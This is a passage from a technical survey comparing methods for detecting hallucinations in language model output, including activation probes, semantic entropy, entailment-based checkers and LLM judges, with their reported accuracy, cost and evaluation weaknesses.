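The same network trained on embeddings from BERT, an older text model, averaged 54%, and so did asking OPT directly with a few labelled examples in the prompt. OPT's activations evidently contained information about truth that neither method extracted. But OPT is far larger than BERT, so part of the gap may come from how much each model had learned. Most of the test sentences were also simple statements that the researchers fed to the model, and these are easier to label than the answers people get from a model in practice.

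### Predicting disagreement without sampling

Most probes need someone to label which answers are correct. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoided this by using semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among sampled answers, as the training label. For each training question, they generated one answer and saved its activation, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They divided the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups and fitted a logistic regression to predict the group from the saved activation.

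Kossen and colleagues compared semantic entropy probes with ordinary probes trained on correctness labels. On question sets that both had seen in training, their average AUROCs were within 3 points of each other for every model. On a question set left out of training, the semantic entropy probes scored 2 to 11 points higher, depending on the model. Sampling the ten extra answers gave better results than either kind of probe but took about ten times as much compute.

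One experiment suggests that the probe tracks uncertainty. When the researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer, its accuracy on trivia questions rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, even though it was trained on questions without passages. The high scores on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, are less convincing. Many of its questions have yes-or-no answers, which limits how much the model's answers can vary, so a probe can do well just by recognizing the type of question.

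Because these probes predict disagreement, they probably also miss errors that a model repeats every time. The models in this study date from 2023 and 2024, and their answers were at most about a sentence long.

### Finding invented details in long answers

A long answer can mix a correct date with an invented name, so one score for the whole answer isn't much help. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token as the model produces it. They focused on entities such as people, organizations, places, dates and citations because they have clear boundaries in the text and can be looked up.

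To get labels, Obeso and colleagues asked models for long answers about scientific topics, famous people, court cases and published research, with as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence, and marked each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two groups as hallucinated and gave every token the label of its entity.

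These labels are useful but noisy. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a separate test, the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling system caught 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as errors.

The training method has to allow for entities that are only partly wrong, such as "born in 2002", where perhaps only the final "02" is false. Training therefore starts by scoring all the tokens separately, then gradually shifts to the highest-scoring token in each entity. An invented entity needs only one high-scoring token, while every token in a correct entity has to score low.

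Obeso and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, and repeated the main tests on Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. Apart from the Mistral model, which dates from January 2025, all of these came out in 2024. For each of the two Llama models they tested a plain linear probe and a LoRA probe, which also adds small trainable adjustments to the language model's own layers. The results for Llama-3.3-70B were as follows, with recall measured at a false positive rate of 10%:

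| Test set | Measure | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | AUROC | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| | Recall | 30% | 39% | 65% | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | AUROC | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| | Recall | 24% | 26% | 65% | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| | Recall | 50% | 55% | 86% | 95% |
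| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | AUROC | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| | Recall | 43% | 40% | 69% | 65% |

The probes had no training examples from HealthBench or MATH, so their scores there are encouraging. Their advantage over token probabilities is less consistent on short answers. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, a score based on the spread of next-token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe.

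The test may partly explain the large gap on long answers. The same labelling system produced both the training and test labels for these answers, so a probe can learn the system's patterns, including some of its mistakes. Perplexity and semantic entropy are not trained on those labels. Semantic entropy was also designed for short answers, and the researchers had to adapt it. A gap of 0.16 or more in AUROC is still too big to dismiss for these reasons, but a test with human labels would probably measure it more accurately.

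For example, if a long answer contains 50 entities and 10 are invented, the linear probe would flag six or seven of the invented ones and about four of the 40 real ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production use. When they made Llama-3.3-70B stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score was too high, meaningfully reducing hallucinations also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The method also targets invented entities, so it can miss a false claim about two real people.

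Training probes on short answers would take less work, because the right answer is already known. But on long answers, probes trained only on short ones had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones, regardless of the number of training examples. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones.

Unlike linear probes, LoRA probes adjust the model's layers, which can change what it writes. Adding a penalty for such changes kept Llama-3.1-8B's text close to the original, and the probe still had an AUROC of 0.89 on LongFact.

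### Scoring the question before the answer exists

A detector that waits for the full answer adds a delay if the system then has to start again with a stronger model. *HALT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small neural network to estimate, from the middle-layer activations for the question's tokens, whether the model will answer correctly. This detector runs while the model is already generating, so a low-risk answer reaches the user with no added delay.

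Bhatnagar and colleagues tested this on three question-answering sets (TriviaQA, NQ-Open and WebQuestions) and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. GPT-4o labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers. The AUROCs for Qwen-2.5-7B were:

| Detector | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | MMLU-Pro | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| HALT, question only | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
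| HALT, with the answer | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

With Llama 2 and Gemma 3 as well, the question-only version beat semantic entropy in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set. Its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.87. Adding the answer's activations raised the AUROC by 1 to 7 points, but that version can't run until the model has answered.

Bhatnagar and colleagues say detection adds less than a thousandth of the computation the language model needs for one token. That seems too low for the detector in their main experiments, a small transformer with at least 4 million parameters. On a 15-token question, it would need about 60 million multiplications, nearly 1% of what a 7-billion-parameter model uses to produce one token. This is still trivial compared with the computation needed for a whole answer.

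A question-only score predicts how hard the question is for the model. If the model answers the same question twice, once correctly and once incorrectly, both answers get the same score. The score may be good enough for choosing which model should handle a question, but readers can't use it to tell which sentence to distrust.

The preprint also looks unfinished. Its introduction has the placeholder "xxx" where it should give the improvement from sending risky questions to a stronger model. It claims that accuracy rises to 97.7% when the system answers only the 40% of questions with the most confident scores. That claim needs checking, because the preprint gives Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA as 85.7% in one place and 56.7% in another.

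### Using a separate model as an observer

The probes above read the internal states of the model that wrote the answer, so they can't be used with most closed models. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) had a separate open model read a source followed by a sentence about it. They then fitted a logistic regression to that model's activation at the final full stop to predict whether the source supported the sentence.

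They tested it on 1,000 examples from each of two sets of news articles, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, and on ContraTales, a new set of 2,000 short stories. Some of the stories end by contradicting an earlier fact, as when a bald man goes for a haircut. They reported F1 scores, not AUROCs, of 0.99 on CNN/Daily Mail, 0.97 on XSum and 0.75 on ContraTales. A larger observer, Gemma-2-27B, raised the ContraTales score to 0.84. If half of the stories end in a contradiction, as the paired design suggests, flagging every story would score 0.67, so 0.75 is a modest result.

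The news scores are probably higher than they would be on real errors. A GPT-4.1 model wrote the false sentences after being told to include a made-up detail, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may pick up traces of this process. A probe trained on one news set worked well on the other, but both sets contain the same kind of artificial error.

The probe may also partly measure whether text is new or repeated. When the researchers ran it on a million passages of unrelated text, the passages with the lowest hallucination scores consistently contained repetition. They also pushed a model's activations away from the "hallucination" direction while it wrote summaries. At the strongest setting, 84% of the summaries were repetitive, and a judge still found hallucinations in 35%. New material in a news summary is often unsupported, so a probe that only detected new material could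 score well without checking any facts.

An observer also takes much more computation than a probe on the model that is already running. Reading 1,000 tokens of source and answer with a 9-billion-parameter model takes about as many multiplications as generating 1,000 tokens with it, though reading is faster because the model can process the tokens in parallel. *Do transformers notice their own mistakes?* (Jayasekara, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), the team's own summary of the work, reports that most of the experiments fitted on a single GPU. A much smaller observer, GPT-2-small, reached an F1 of 0.78 on CNN/Daily Mail.

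### Training on 250 examples

Labelled answers are often harder to get than computing time, especially in a specialized field. Belikova, Polev and colleagues (2025), in *Data-efficient Meta-models for Evaluation of Context-based Questions and Answers in LLMs*, tested how few labelled answers a detector needs. As in the observer design, a separate model of 7 to 9 billion parameters reads the documents, question and answer. The researchers compress either its activations or measurements of its attention to the documents into a short list of numbers, which a small classifier (the meta-model) uses to predict whether the answer is hallucinated. Of the classifiers they tested, TabPFNv2, a model already trained to work with small tables of data, did best on average.

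The test sets were EManual (questions about product manuals), ExpertQA (questions from specialists) and the question-answering part of RAGTruth. The researchers compared the meta-models with a plain GPT-4o judge and with RAGAS, a more elaborate checking procedure that also uses GPT-4o. The AUROCs were:

| Detector | EManual | ExpertQA | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-models, 50 examples | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
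| Meta-models, 250 examples | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Meta-models, 500 examples | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Meta-models, 1,000 examples | 0.64 | 0.80 | not tested |
| GPT-4o judge | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Belikova and colleagues conclude that 250 examples are enough to perform comparably to strong proprietary baselines. This is fair for the plain judge, which the meta-models beat on two of the three sets, but not for RAGAS, which was ahead by 0.05 to 0.23. On EManual, the detector trained on 250 examples was not much better than guessing. GPT-4 also wrote the labels for EManual and ExpertQA, which may favour the methods that use GPT-4o. The RAGTruth results are the most trustworthy because humans labelled that set.

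### Access, labels and retraining

When a model's activations are hidden, a probe on a second model can still work well. When Obeso and colleagues used LoRA probes to check text from other models, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result for text from the probe's own model. But those were all open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and none of the studies here probed a model that writes hidden reasoning before it answers.

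A probe must be refitted when the model it reads changes, because the same position in an activation can mean something different in another model. A team that runs its own observer can at least decide when to refit the probe.

Whether the old labels are still usable depends on what they describe. Labels like those of Obeso and colleagues record whether a name in a particular text is invented, which doesn't depend on the model reading the text. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B as on Mistral's own answers, with AUROCs within 0.02. HALT's labels record whether a particular model answered a question correctly. A better model will correctly answer some questions the old one got wrong, so the labels have to be collected again, as do the sampled answers used to train a semantic entropy probe.

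## How well do small text-checking models work?

Small models that read a source and an answer together catch many errors that embedding similarity misses. Those with published timings take roughly 20 to 170 milliseconds per answer. Small models work best when a short source states the relevant fact plainly. When checking an answer requires a calculation, several do no better than guessing.

### Reading both texts together

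An embedding detector compares separate vectors for the source and the answer, but a text-checking model takes both texts as a single input. Its attention layers interpret each token using all the others, so they can connect "died in 2009" in the answer with "died in 2019" in the source. If the training examples include sentences made false by a changed date, the model can learn to treat the mismatch as an error.

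Reading the source and answer together takes more computation than comparing embeddings. A search system can embed its documents once and store the vectors, but a text-checking model has to read the source again for every new answer.

### Splitting an answer and combining the scores

An entailment model gives probabilities for support, contradiction and neither (the neutral class), which add up to 1. Most detectors of this kind score each sentence or claim in the answer separately, then combine the scores into one.

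Suppose a detector gives the four sentences of an answer support probabilities of 0.96, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.10, and flags answers that score below 0.50. The answer passes if its score is the mean, 0.74, but is flagged if its score is the minimum, 0.10. The minimum is better at catching a single error, but misjudging one sound sentence is enough to cause a false alarm, and this is more likely in longer answers.

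Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, propose a detector called HallDetect that uses a compromise between the two:

1. A language model with 7 to 9 billion parameters copies up to ten claims out of the answer.
2. Software divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives at most 31 overlapping passages.
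3. An entailment model with 435 million parameters scores each claim against each passage.
4. The claim's score is its highest entailment probability minus its highest contradiction probability, which may come from different passages.
5. If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the answer. Otherwise it takes the geometric mean of the scores and flags the answer if the result is 0.50 or lower.

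In the paper's illustration, a news story says that Mayor Ortiz praised a light-rail extension and that a council member voted against it. A summary of the story says that the mayor opposed the extension. The highest entailment probability for this claim is 0.18 and the highest contradiction probability is 0.86, so it scores −0.68. The summary also mentions underground parking at the new stations, which is not in the story. That claim scores 0.06 − 0.21 = −0.15, which is enough to flag the summary even though nothing in the story strongly contradicts the claim. Because each claim is compared with up to 31 passages, a weak contradiction like this can fairly easily turn up by chance.

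The geometric mean is more lenient when an invented detail scores just above zero. If one claim scores 0.04 and the rest score 0.90, an answer with four claims gets 0.41, which HallDetect flags, but an answer with ten claims gets 0.66, which passes.

On QAGS, a set of news summaries with human labels, HallDetect's recall was 96% to 100%, depending on which language model extracted the claims. Its precision was 58% to 64%. When the same entailment model checked the whole summary against the whole article, recall was 52% and precision was 83%. Splitting the summary into claims therefore seems to help find errors, but HallDetect also splits the source, and Oukelmoun and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately. On summaries of dialogue, HallDetect's precision was only 21% to 22%, so nearly four out of five flags were false alarms.

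HallDetect also takes more compute than it appears to. Checking an answer with ten claims can take 310 runs of the entailment model, and the method also uses a language model that may be as large as the one that wrote the answer. The paper gives no timings.

Splitting a text into separate facts may not always be necessary. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) point out in *MiniCheck* that a biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 separate facts, so checking each one against five documents takes 130 to 205 runs. They trained a 770-million-parameter model to check a whole sentence at a time, even if it contains several facts.

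Tang and colleagues trained MiniCheck on 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. To make the synthetic examples, they had GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact in a claim, so that the fact followed only from both together. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the sentences, which supported the claim, and other documents with one sentence left out, which usually didn't. MiniCheck matched the GPT-4 of early 2024 at about 1/400 of the cost, without needing to split sentences into facts.

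### Labelling each token

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) labels the answer's tokens directly, which avoids the problem of combining claims. The detector is built on ModernBERT, a text-reading model that accepts up to 8,192 tokens. It reads the source documents, the question and the answer in one pass and gives each answer token a probability of being unsupported. It then highlights each span of consecutive tokens with probabilities above 0.50.

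In one RAGTruth example, the source text defines the third quartile as the value that separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%, but one answer has "highest 75%". The annotators marked those two words as an error, and a token classifier learns from many examples like this.

The larger version of LettuceDetect has 396 million parameters. These are its results for whole answers on RAGTruth, next to the F1 that a detector would get by flagging everything:

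| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 65.9% | 75.0% | 70.2% | 30% |
| Descriptions from data | 90.5% | 86.7% | 88.5% | 78% |
| News summaries | 64.0% | 55.9% | 59.7% | 37% |
| All tasks | 80.4% | 78.1% | 79.2% | 52% |

The overall figures imply a false positive rate of about 10%. A smaller version with 150 million parameters had an overall F1 of 76.1%. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model used as a judge, had an F1 of 63.4%, with 98% recall but 47% precision. The best F1 that Kovács and Recski cite is 83.9%, from an 8-billion-parameter model trained for the task.

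LettuceDetect processes 30 to 60 answers per second on one GPU. It is less reliable at finding exactly which words are hallucinated. Measured by character overlap, it found 54% of the hallucinated text and had an F1 score of 58.9%.

These are strong results for such a small model, but LettuceDetect had an advantage over the GPT-4 Turbo judge. Kovács and Recski trained it on other examples from RAGTruth, with the same tasks and the same older answering models, and they didn't test it on another dataset. LettuceDetect has since gained support for seven languages, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) added Danish and Icelandic.

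### Calibrated scores and an option to abstain

A developer can train a classifier to combine the scores instead of choosing the mean or the minimum in advance. *HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025), which is unrelated to the HALT probe that scores questions, does this with two existing entailment models. It divides the source and the answer into 320-token windows and scores pairs of windows with both models. A simple classifier then receives the maximum and mean of these scores, the texts' lengths, and measures of word overlap.

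They then calibrated the output, so that a score of 0.80 should mean an 80% chance of hallucination. A calibrated detector can abstain when its score is too uncertain, and leave those answers to a person or a stronger detector. The results on HaluEval were:

| Task | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Precision when abstaining on about 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 98.4% | 97.4% | 2% | 99.8% |
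| Summaries | 71.2% | 85.1% | 34% | 79.8% |
| Dialogue | 70.6% | 77.6% | 32% | 78.3% |

The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy. Abstaining made the flags more precise but lowered recall from 85% to 77% on summaries and from 78% to 67% on dialogue, based on the published F1 scores.

The question-answering result probably reflects HaluEval's deliberately generated errors as much as the method, because a classifier given text lengths can learn differences in style. Sinha's simplified imitation of HALT-RAG raised far more false alarms on HaluEval. Goswami and Kurra also appear to have fitted the calibration on the same predictions they used to measure it, which would make the calibration look better than it would be on new data. They didn't measure latency.

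### HHEM and MiniCheck on shared tests

HHEM, a small open model from the company Vectara, scores how consistent two pieces of text are. Several papers compare it with MiniCheck, but their figures for the same model sometimes differ widely.

Two papers report very different results for HHEM on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, where 160 of 900 answers contain hallucinations. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 86% accuracy, while the precision and recall in *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System* (Yang and Huang, 2026) imply about 45%. In the first test, HHEM caught roughly 52% of the answers with hallucinations and wrongly flagged 7% of the others. In the second, it caught 73% and wrongly flagged 62%. The two teams may have used different thresholds or combined the question and answer differently.

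HHEM's accuracy on HaluEval's question-answering examples also varied between tests. It was 67% in the test by Liu and colleagues and 77% in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025). Anyone who plans to use HHEM should therefore measure its accuracy with their own threshold and input format. In the 2025 test, HHEM finished in 10 minutes, while KnowHalu, a much more elaborate method, took about eight hours.

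How MiniCheck ranks against other models depends on the benchmark. It also comes in a 7-billion-parameter version, which according to *FaithLens* (2025) was trained on 35,000 private examples written by a much larger Llama model. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists that version's balanced accuracy as 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled claims assembled by Tang and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77.2% and GPT-4o 75.9%, though both date from 2024.

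Liu and colleagues got less favourable results on seven other test sets. They used macro F1, which is the average of the F1 for hallucinated answers and the F1 for sound ones. The averages below cover all seven sets:

| Model | Parameters | Average | CovidQA | FinanceBench | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 110 million | 57.6% | 57.5% | 40.9% | 46.6% |
| MiniCheck | 783 million | 62.3% | 75.5% | 42.5% | 49.7% |
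| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 68.5% | 88.1% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | not public | 75.4% | 90.8% | 60.8% | 66.9% |
| o4-mini as a judge | not public | 82.6% | 94.2% | 88.9% | 76.3% |

MiniCheck-7B came close to GPT-4.1 on CovidQA, a set of medical questions. It fell much further behind o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, on FinanceBench and DROP.

Accuracy may also depend on whether the model checks single sentences or whole answers. Tang and colleagues designed MiniCheck to check single sentences, which make up most of LLM-AggreFact. On the RAGTruth portion of that benchmark, MiniCheck-7B had a balanced accuracy of 84%. Liu and colleagues' results for whole answers to RAGTruth questions correspond to 67%.

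### Arithmetic and inference

FinanceBench involves a lot of calculation, and DROP tests reasoning about details in a passage. Suppose a report shows revenue rising from $200 million to $230 million in a year, and an answer gives the increase as 15%. The source supports this, but the model has to calculate 30/200 to confirm it. A model that mainly matches statements with similar wording can't distinguish 15% from 18%.

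On FinanceBench, HHEM classified 51% of the answers correctly and the original MiniCheck classified 53% correctly. Half of the answers were wrong, so guessing would get 50%.

A small model's accuracy also depends on whether it reasons before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B, a general language model that can write out its reasoning first. It scored 56.7% on FinanceBench and 52.3% on DROP with reasoning turned off, and 83.0% and 76.2% with it on. HalluGuard, a checker trained from Qwen3-4B, fell from 75.7% to 67.6% on LLM-AggreFact when its developers turned reasoning off. According to Liu and colleagues, reasoning takes about 1.8 times as long, so a small reasoning model may be a better choice than an entailment model for financial reports.

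### Evidence in several passages

A detector that checks each passage separately can miss support that is split between two of them. Yang and Huang give an example in which the claim is "Capital of CountryA is CityA". A passage saying that CityA is a capital city gives the claim an entailment score of 0.03, and a passage saying that CityA is in CountryA gives it 0.12. Together they give 0.63. (Strictly, CityA could still be a regional capital.)

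The framework tries to join related passages before checking the answer. It embeds each chunk of the retrieved documents, links chunks with similar embeddings, and merges linked chunks into groups. An entailment model then scores the answer against every group, and a relevance model sets each group's weight. Embeddings are better suited to grouping passages than to detecting hallucinations, because grouping only requires them to show which passages are about related subjects.

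Yang and Huang tested the framework on questions that require two documents. DeepSeek-V3 had written the wrong answers, and the times are from an RTX 4090 graphics card except for GPT-4o, which ran through an API:

| Detector | Accuracy | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM alone | 52.9% | 25 ms |
| Framework with HHEM | 82.4% | 85 ms |
| MiniCheck alone | 80.6% | 165 ms |
| Framework with MiniCheck | 85.6% | 165 ms |
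| GPT-4o as a judge | 81.2% | 520 ms |

The improvement over HHEM alone is large. On the hardest questions, removing the step that groups passages lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 63.1%, so grouping seems to account for much of the improvement. MiniCheck gained far less, probably because its training already included evidence split between sentences.

Yang and Huang claim in their abstract that their framework has an advantage of over 30% over all models with fewer than a billion parameters. But their results include Qwen3-0.6B with reasoning, which scores 67.4%, 15 percentage points below the framework. That is a relative advantage of 22%. The two MiniCheck timings are also puzzling, because the framework runs MiniCheck and two other models but supposedly takes no longer than MiniCheck alone.

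On RAGTruth, the framework's F1 was 85.8% for question answering and 73.7% for summaries. For descriptions written from data it was 41.0%, about half of what flagging everything would score. Yang and Huang suggest that embeddings don't capture the structure of tables well. They report an overall F1 of 72.2%, but weighting the three scores by the number of hallucinations in each task gives only about 55%. The overall figure needs checking, though the question-answering result may still be right.

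### Long sources

Splitting a long document into passages can separate a statement from the evidence for it. HALT-RAG's windows don't overlap, so it can't detect a contradiction that depends on text from two windows. Splitting can also leave a pronoun without the name it refers to. If one passage introduces Maria Chen and the next reads "She resigned in May", an entailment model given only the second passage can't confirm that Chen resigned. Oukelmoun and colleagues identify this problem as the main bottleneck in HallDetect, where it produces false contradictions.

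A longer input limit reduces the need to split documents, but there is little evidence on how well LettuceDetect handles very long ones. Kovács and Recski limited its training inputs to 4,096 tokens, and the longest example in RAGTruth has 2,632, both far shorter than a 100-page contract.

### True statements that the source doesn't contain

When a true detail is missing from the source, such as "in Paris" in the Eiffel Tower example, an entailment model should label it neutral. Flagging that detail is a false alarm if the detector is meant to catch only false statements.

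A developer could reduce these false alarms by flagging only contradictions, but the detector would then miss invented details that the source doesn't contradict, such as the underground parking. In Goswami and Kurra's tests on summaries, removing the entailment scores lowered F1 by 4.5 points, while removing the contradiction scores lowered it by 2.1. This suggests that missing support was a more useful sign of hallucination than contradiction.

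Some detectors don't offer this choice. MiniCheck gives a single support score, and contradicted and neutral statements have the same label in its training data.

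## How much better are the expensive methods, and what do they cost?

Methods that take more time or money are not always better. Generating five extra answers takes about a hundred times as long as computing perplexity, and on factual questions it often detects hallucinations no better. A large model used as a judge detects small factual changes much better than embedding similarity does. But it costs about $4,100 per million answers, and in one recent test it wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the answers that had no hallucinations.

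### Semantic entropy

Computing semantic entropy takes four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Compare every pair of answers with an entailment model. Two answers go in the same group only if each follows from the other.
3. Give each group a probability p. In the simplest version, this is the group's share of the answers.
4. Compute the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, and flag the answer if H is above a threshold.

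Suppose a model answers "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" ten times:

| Group | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 1887 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1900 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

If all ten answers agreed, the entropy would be 0. If they were all different, it would be ln 10, or 2.30.

The rule groups two answers only if each entails the other. "May 1889" entails "1889", but not the reverse. If two of the six correct answers mention the month, they form a fourth group, and the entropy rises to 1.28 even though they don't contradict the other four.

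### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT also samples extra answers, but it uses them to check the answer the user will see. One version uses an entailment model to estimate how likely each sample is to contradict each sentence of that answer. The detector averages each sentence's probabilities over the samples, and the highest average becomes the answer's score.

For example, five samples might contradict "The tower opened in 1887" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, which average 0.70. If the answer's only other sentence averages 0.05, the whole answer scores 0.70, the higher of the two. Another version uses BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words. This version averages the sentence scores, so a single bad sentence counts for less.

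The two methods can give conflicting results. If all ten samples give 1889 but the answer shown to the user gives 1887, the samples have a semantic entropy of 0, while SelfCheckGPT gives the answer a high score.

### LLM judges

A judge receives the question, the answer, written criteria and usually a source, and returns a verdict. In the customer service example in OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails*, GPT-4o scores each sentence 0 or 1 for factual accuracy, relevance, compliance with company policy and coherence with the conversation. It must also quote the supporting line from the company's documents or explain why there isn't one. A sentence passes only if it scores 1 on all four criteria.

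In one case, the returns policy promises a 50% refund on orders that are 31 to 60 days old. The assistant tells a customer that it can't refund a shirt because the order was placed in the last 60 days. The reply is relevant and coherent, but it scores 0 for factual accuracy and fails.

OpenAI reports a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 1.00 for this judge, but the code counts *accurate* answers as positives. The recall therefore shows that the judge passed every sentence from an accurate answer, but not how many hallucinations it caught. A judge that passed everything would also have a recall of 1.00, and its precision would be 0.97 if 97% of the sentences came from accurate answers. GPT-4o also wrote the test conversations.

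### Checking claims against search results

A judge without a source has to rely on what it learned in training, which may be out of date. One answer in a test set of human-checked responses says that 19 member states of the EU use the euro. The annotators corrected this to 20, but Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, so the number is now 21. A search-based checker can look this up:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
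2. It writes a search query for each claim.
3. A search engine returns documents.
4. An entailment model or a judge decides whether the documents support each claim, contradict it or don't settle it.
5. Software flags the answer if any claim lacks support.

Each step can go wrong. A vague query may return irrelevant documents, and a true claim about an obscure person may have no supporting page. Even the search-based system that Obeso and colleagues used for labelling missed about a fifth of the errors planted to test it.

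### What OpenHalDet found

OpenHalDet (Li and colleagues, June 2026) covers 17 datasets. Eight are question answering, two are mathematics and two are code. The other five cover RAG, summaries, scientific reasoning, tool use and multilingual reading. Four open models answered the questions, and every detector scored the same answers. The methods that need extra samples all used the same five samples.

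Giving detectors more access to the model helped very little on average. Across all the datasets, detectors that use only text had average AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.68, depending on the model, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 for those that also use token probabilities and 0.65 to 0.69 for those that use internal states. On Llama-3.2-3B, the internal-state detectors did slightly worse as a group than the probability-based ones, and their individual AUROCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75.

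Differences between individual methods were much larger. The table gives each detector's overall AUROC across the four models, and the time it took to process 100 answers from Llama-3.2-3B on one data-centre GPU:

| Detector | Extra text generated per answer | Seconds per 100 answers | AUROC, lowest to highest of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | None | 4.5 | 0.65 to 0.73 |
| SAPLMA probe | None | 4.6 | 0.73 to 0.78 |
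| Model states its confidence | One short reply | 10.9 | 0.58 to 0.64 |
| MIND probe | None | 84.3 | 0.74 to 0.76 |
| Model judges its own answer | One longer reply | 173.9 | 0.67 to 0.72 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | Five answers | 441.1 | 0.62 to 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | Five answers | 443.8 | 0.58 to 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Five answers, for training | 452.9 | 0.62 to 0.78 |

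Of the more than four seconds that semantic entropy takes per answer, grouping and scoring the samples accounts for only 74 milliseconds. (The timings also include a method called SAR at 5.1 seconds. That figure appears to leave out its five extra answers, because the other methods that need them all took more than 430 seconds.)

Perplexity beat semantic entropy on all four models, and on all seven datasets that Li and colleagues tried with Llama-3.3-70B, though this ranking can depend on how researchers label the answers. Semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.71 to 0.79 on TriviaQA's trivia questions but only 0.51 to 0.62 on mathematics. Two correct solutions to a mathematics problem can use different steps, so an entailment model may put them in separate groups, which would make a correct answer look uncertain.

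The value of sampling also varied by task. For Llama-3.2-3B, the last column gives the best AUROC of any of the seven sampling methods:

| Task | Perplexity | MIND probe | Best sampling method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| RAG | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Mathematics | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Science | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Code | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
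| Tool use | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Perplexity matched sampling on question answering, RAG and multilingual reading, but was far behind on science and code. Sampling clearly beat both low-compute methods only on summaries and code. This comparison favours sampling because it uses the best of the seven methods, while a user would have to choose one in advance.

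But the probes had an advantage too, since Li and colleagues trained them on labelled answers from each dataset. SAPLMA's average AUROC was about 0.72 on four datasets with full training data, but 0.58 on the same datasets in the timing runs, which used at most 100 answers per dataset, about 60 of them for training. The timing runs' test sets of about 20 answers are too small for a precise comparison, but a probe trained on only a few dozen labelled answers will probably do worse than the tables suggest.

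The lowest AUROCs are also probably too high. For each detector and dataset, the evaluation uses the test answers to set whether high or low detector scores indicate hallucination, so no AUROC can fall below 0.5. One of the coding sets had only 33 test answers, and random detector scores would get an average AUROC of roughly 0.59 on it. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, so its mistakes affect every result. OpenHalDet doesn't include an outside LLM judge or a search-based checker.

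### How often do judges agree with people?

Judges agree with people very often on short factual answers. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), GPT-5 mini matched the human labels on 99% of samples. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), the same judge matched human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA. It missed fewer than 1% of the false answers but rejected 8.5% of the true ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. TruthfulQA has been public for years, so the judge may have seen its answers in training.

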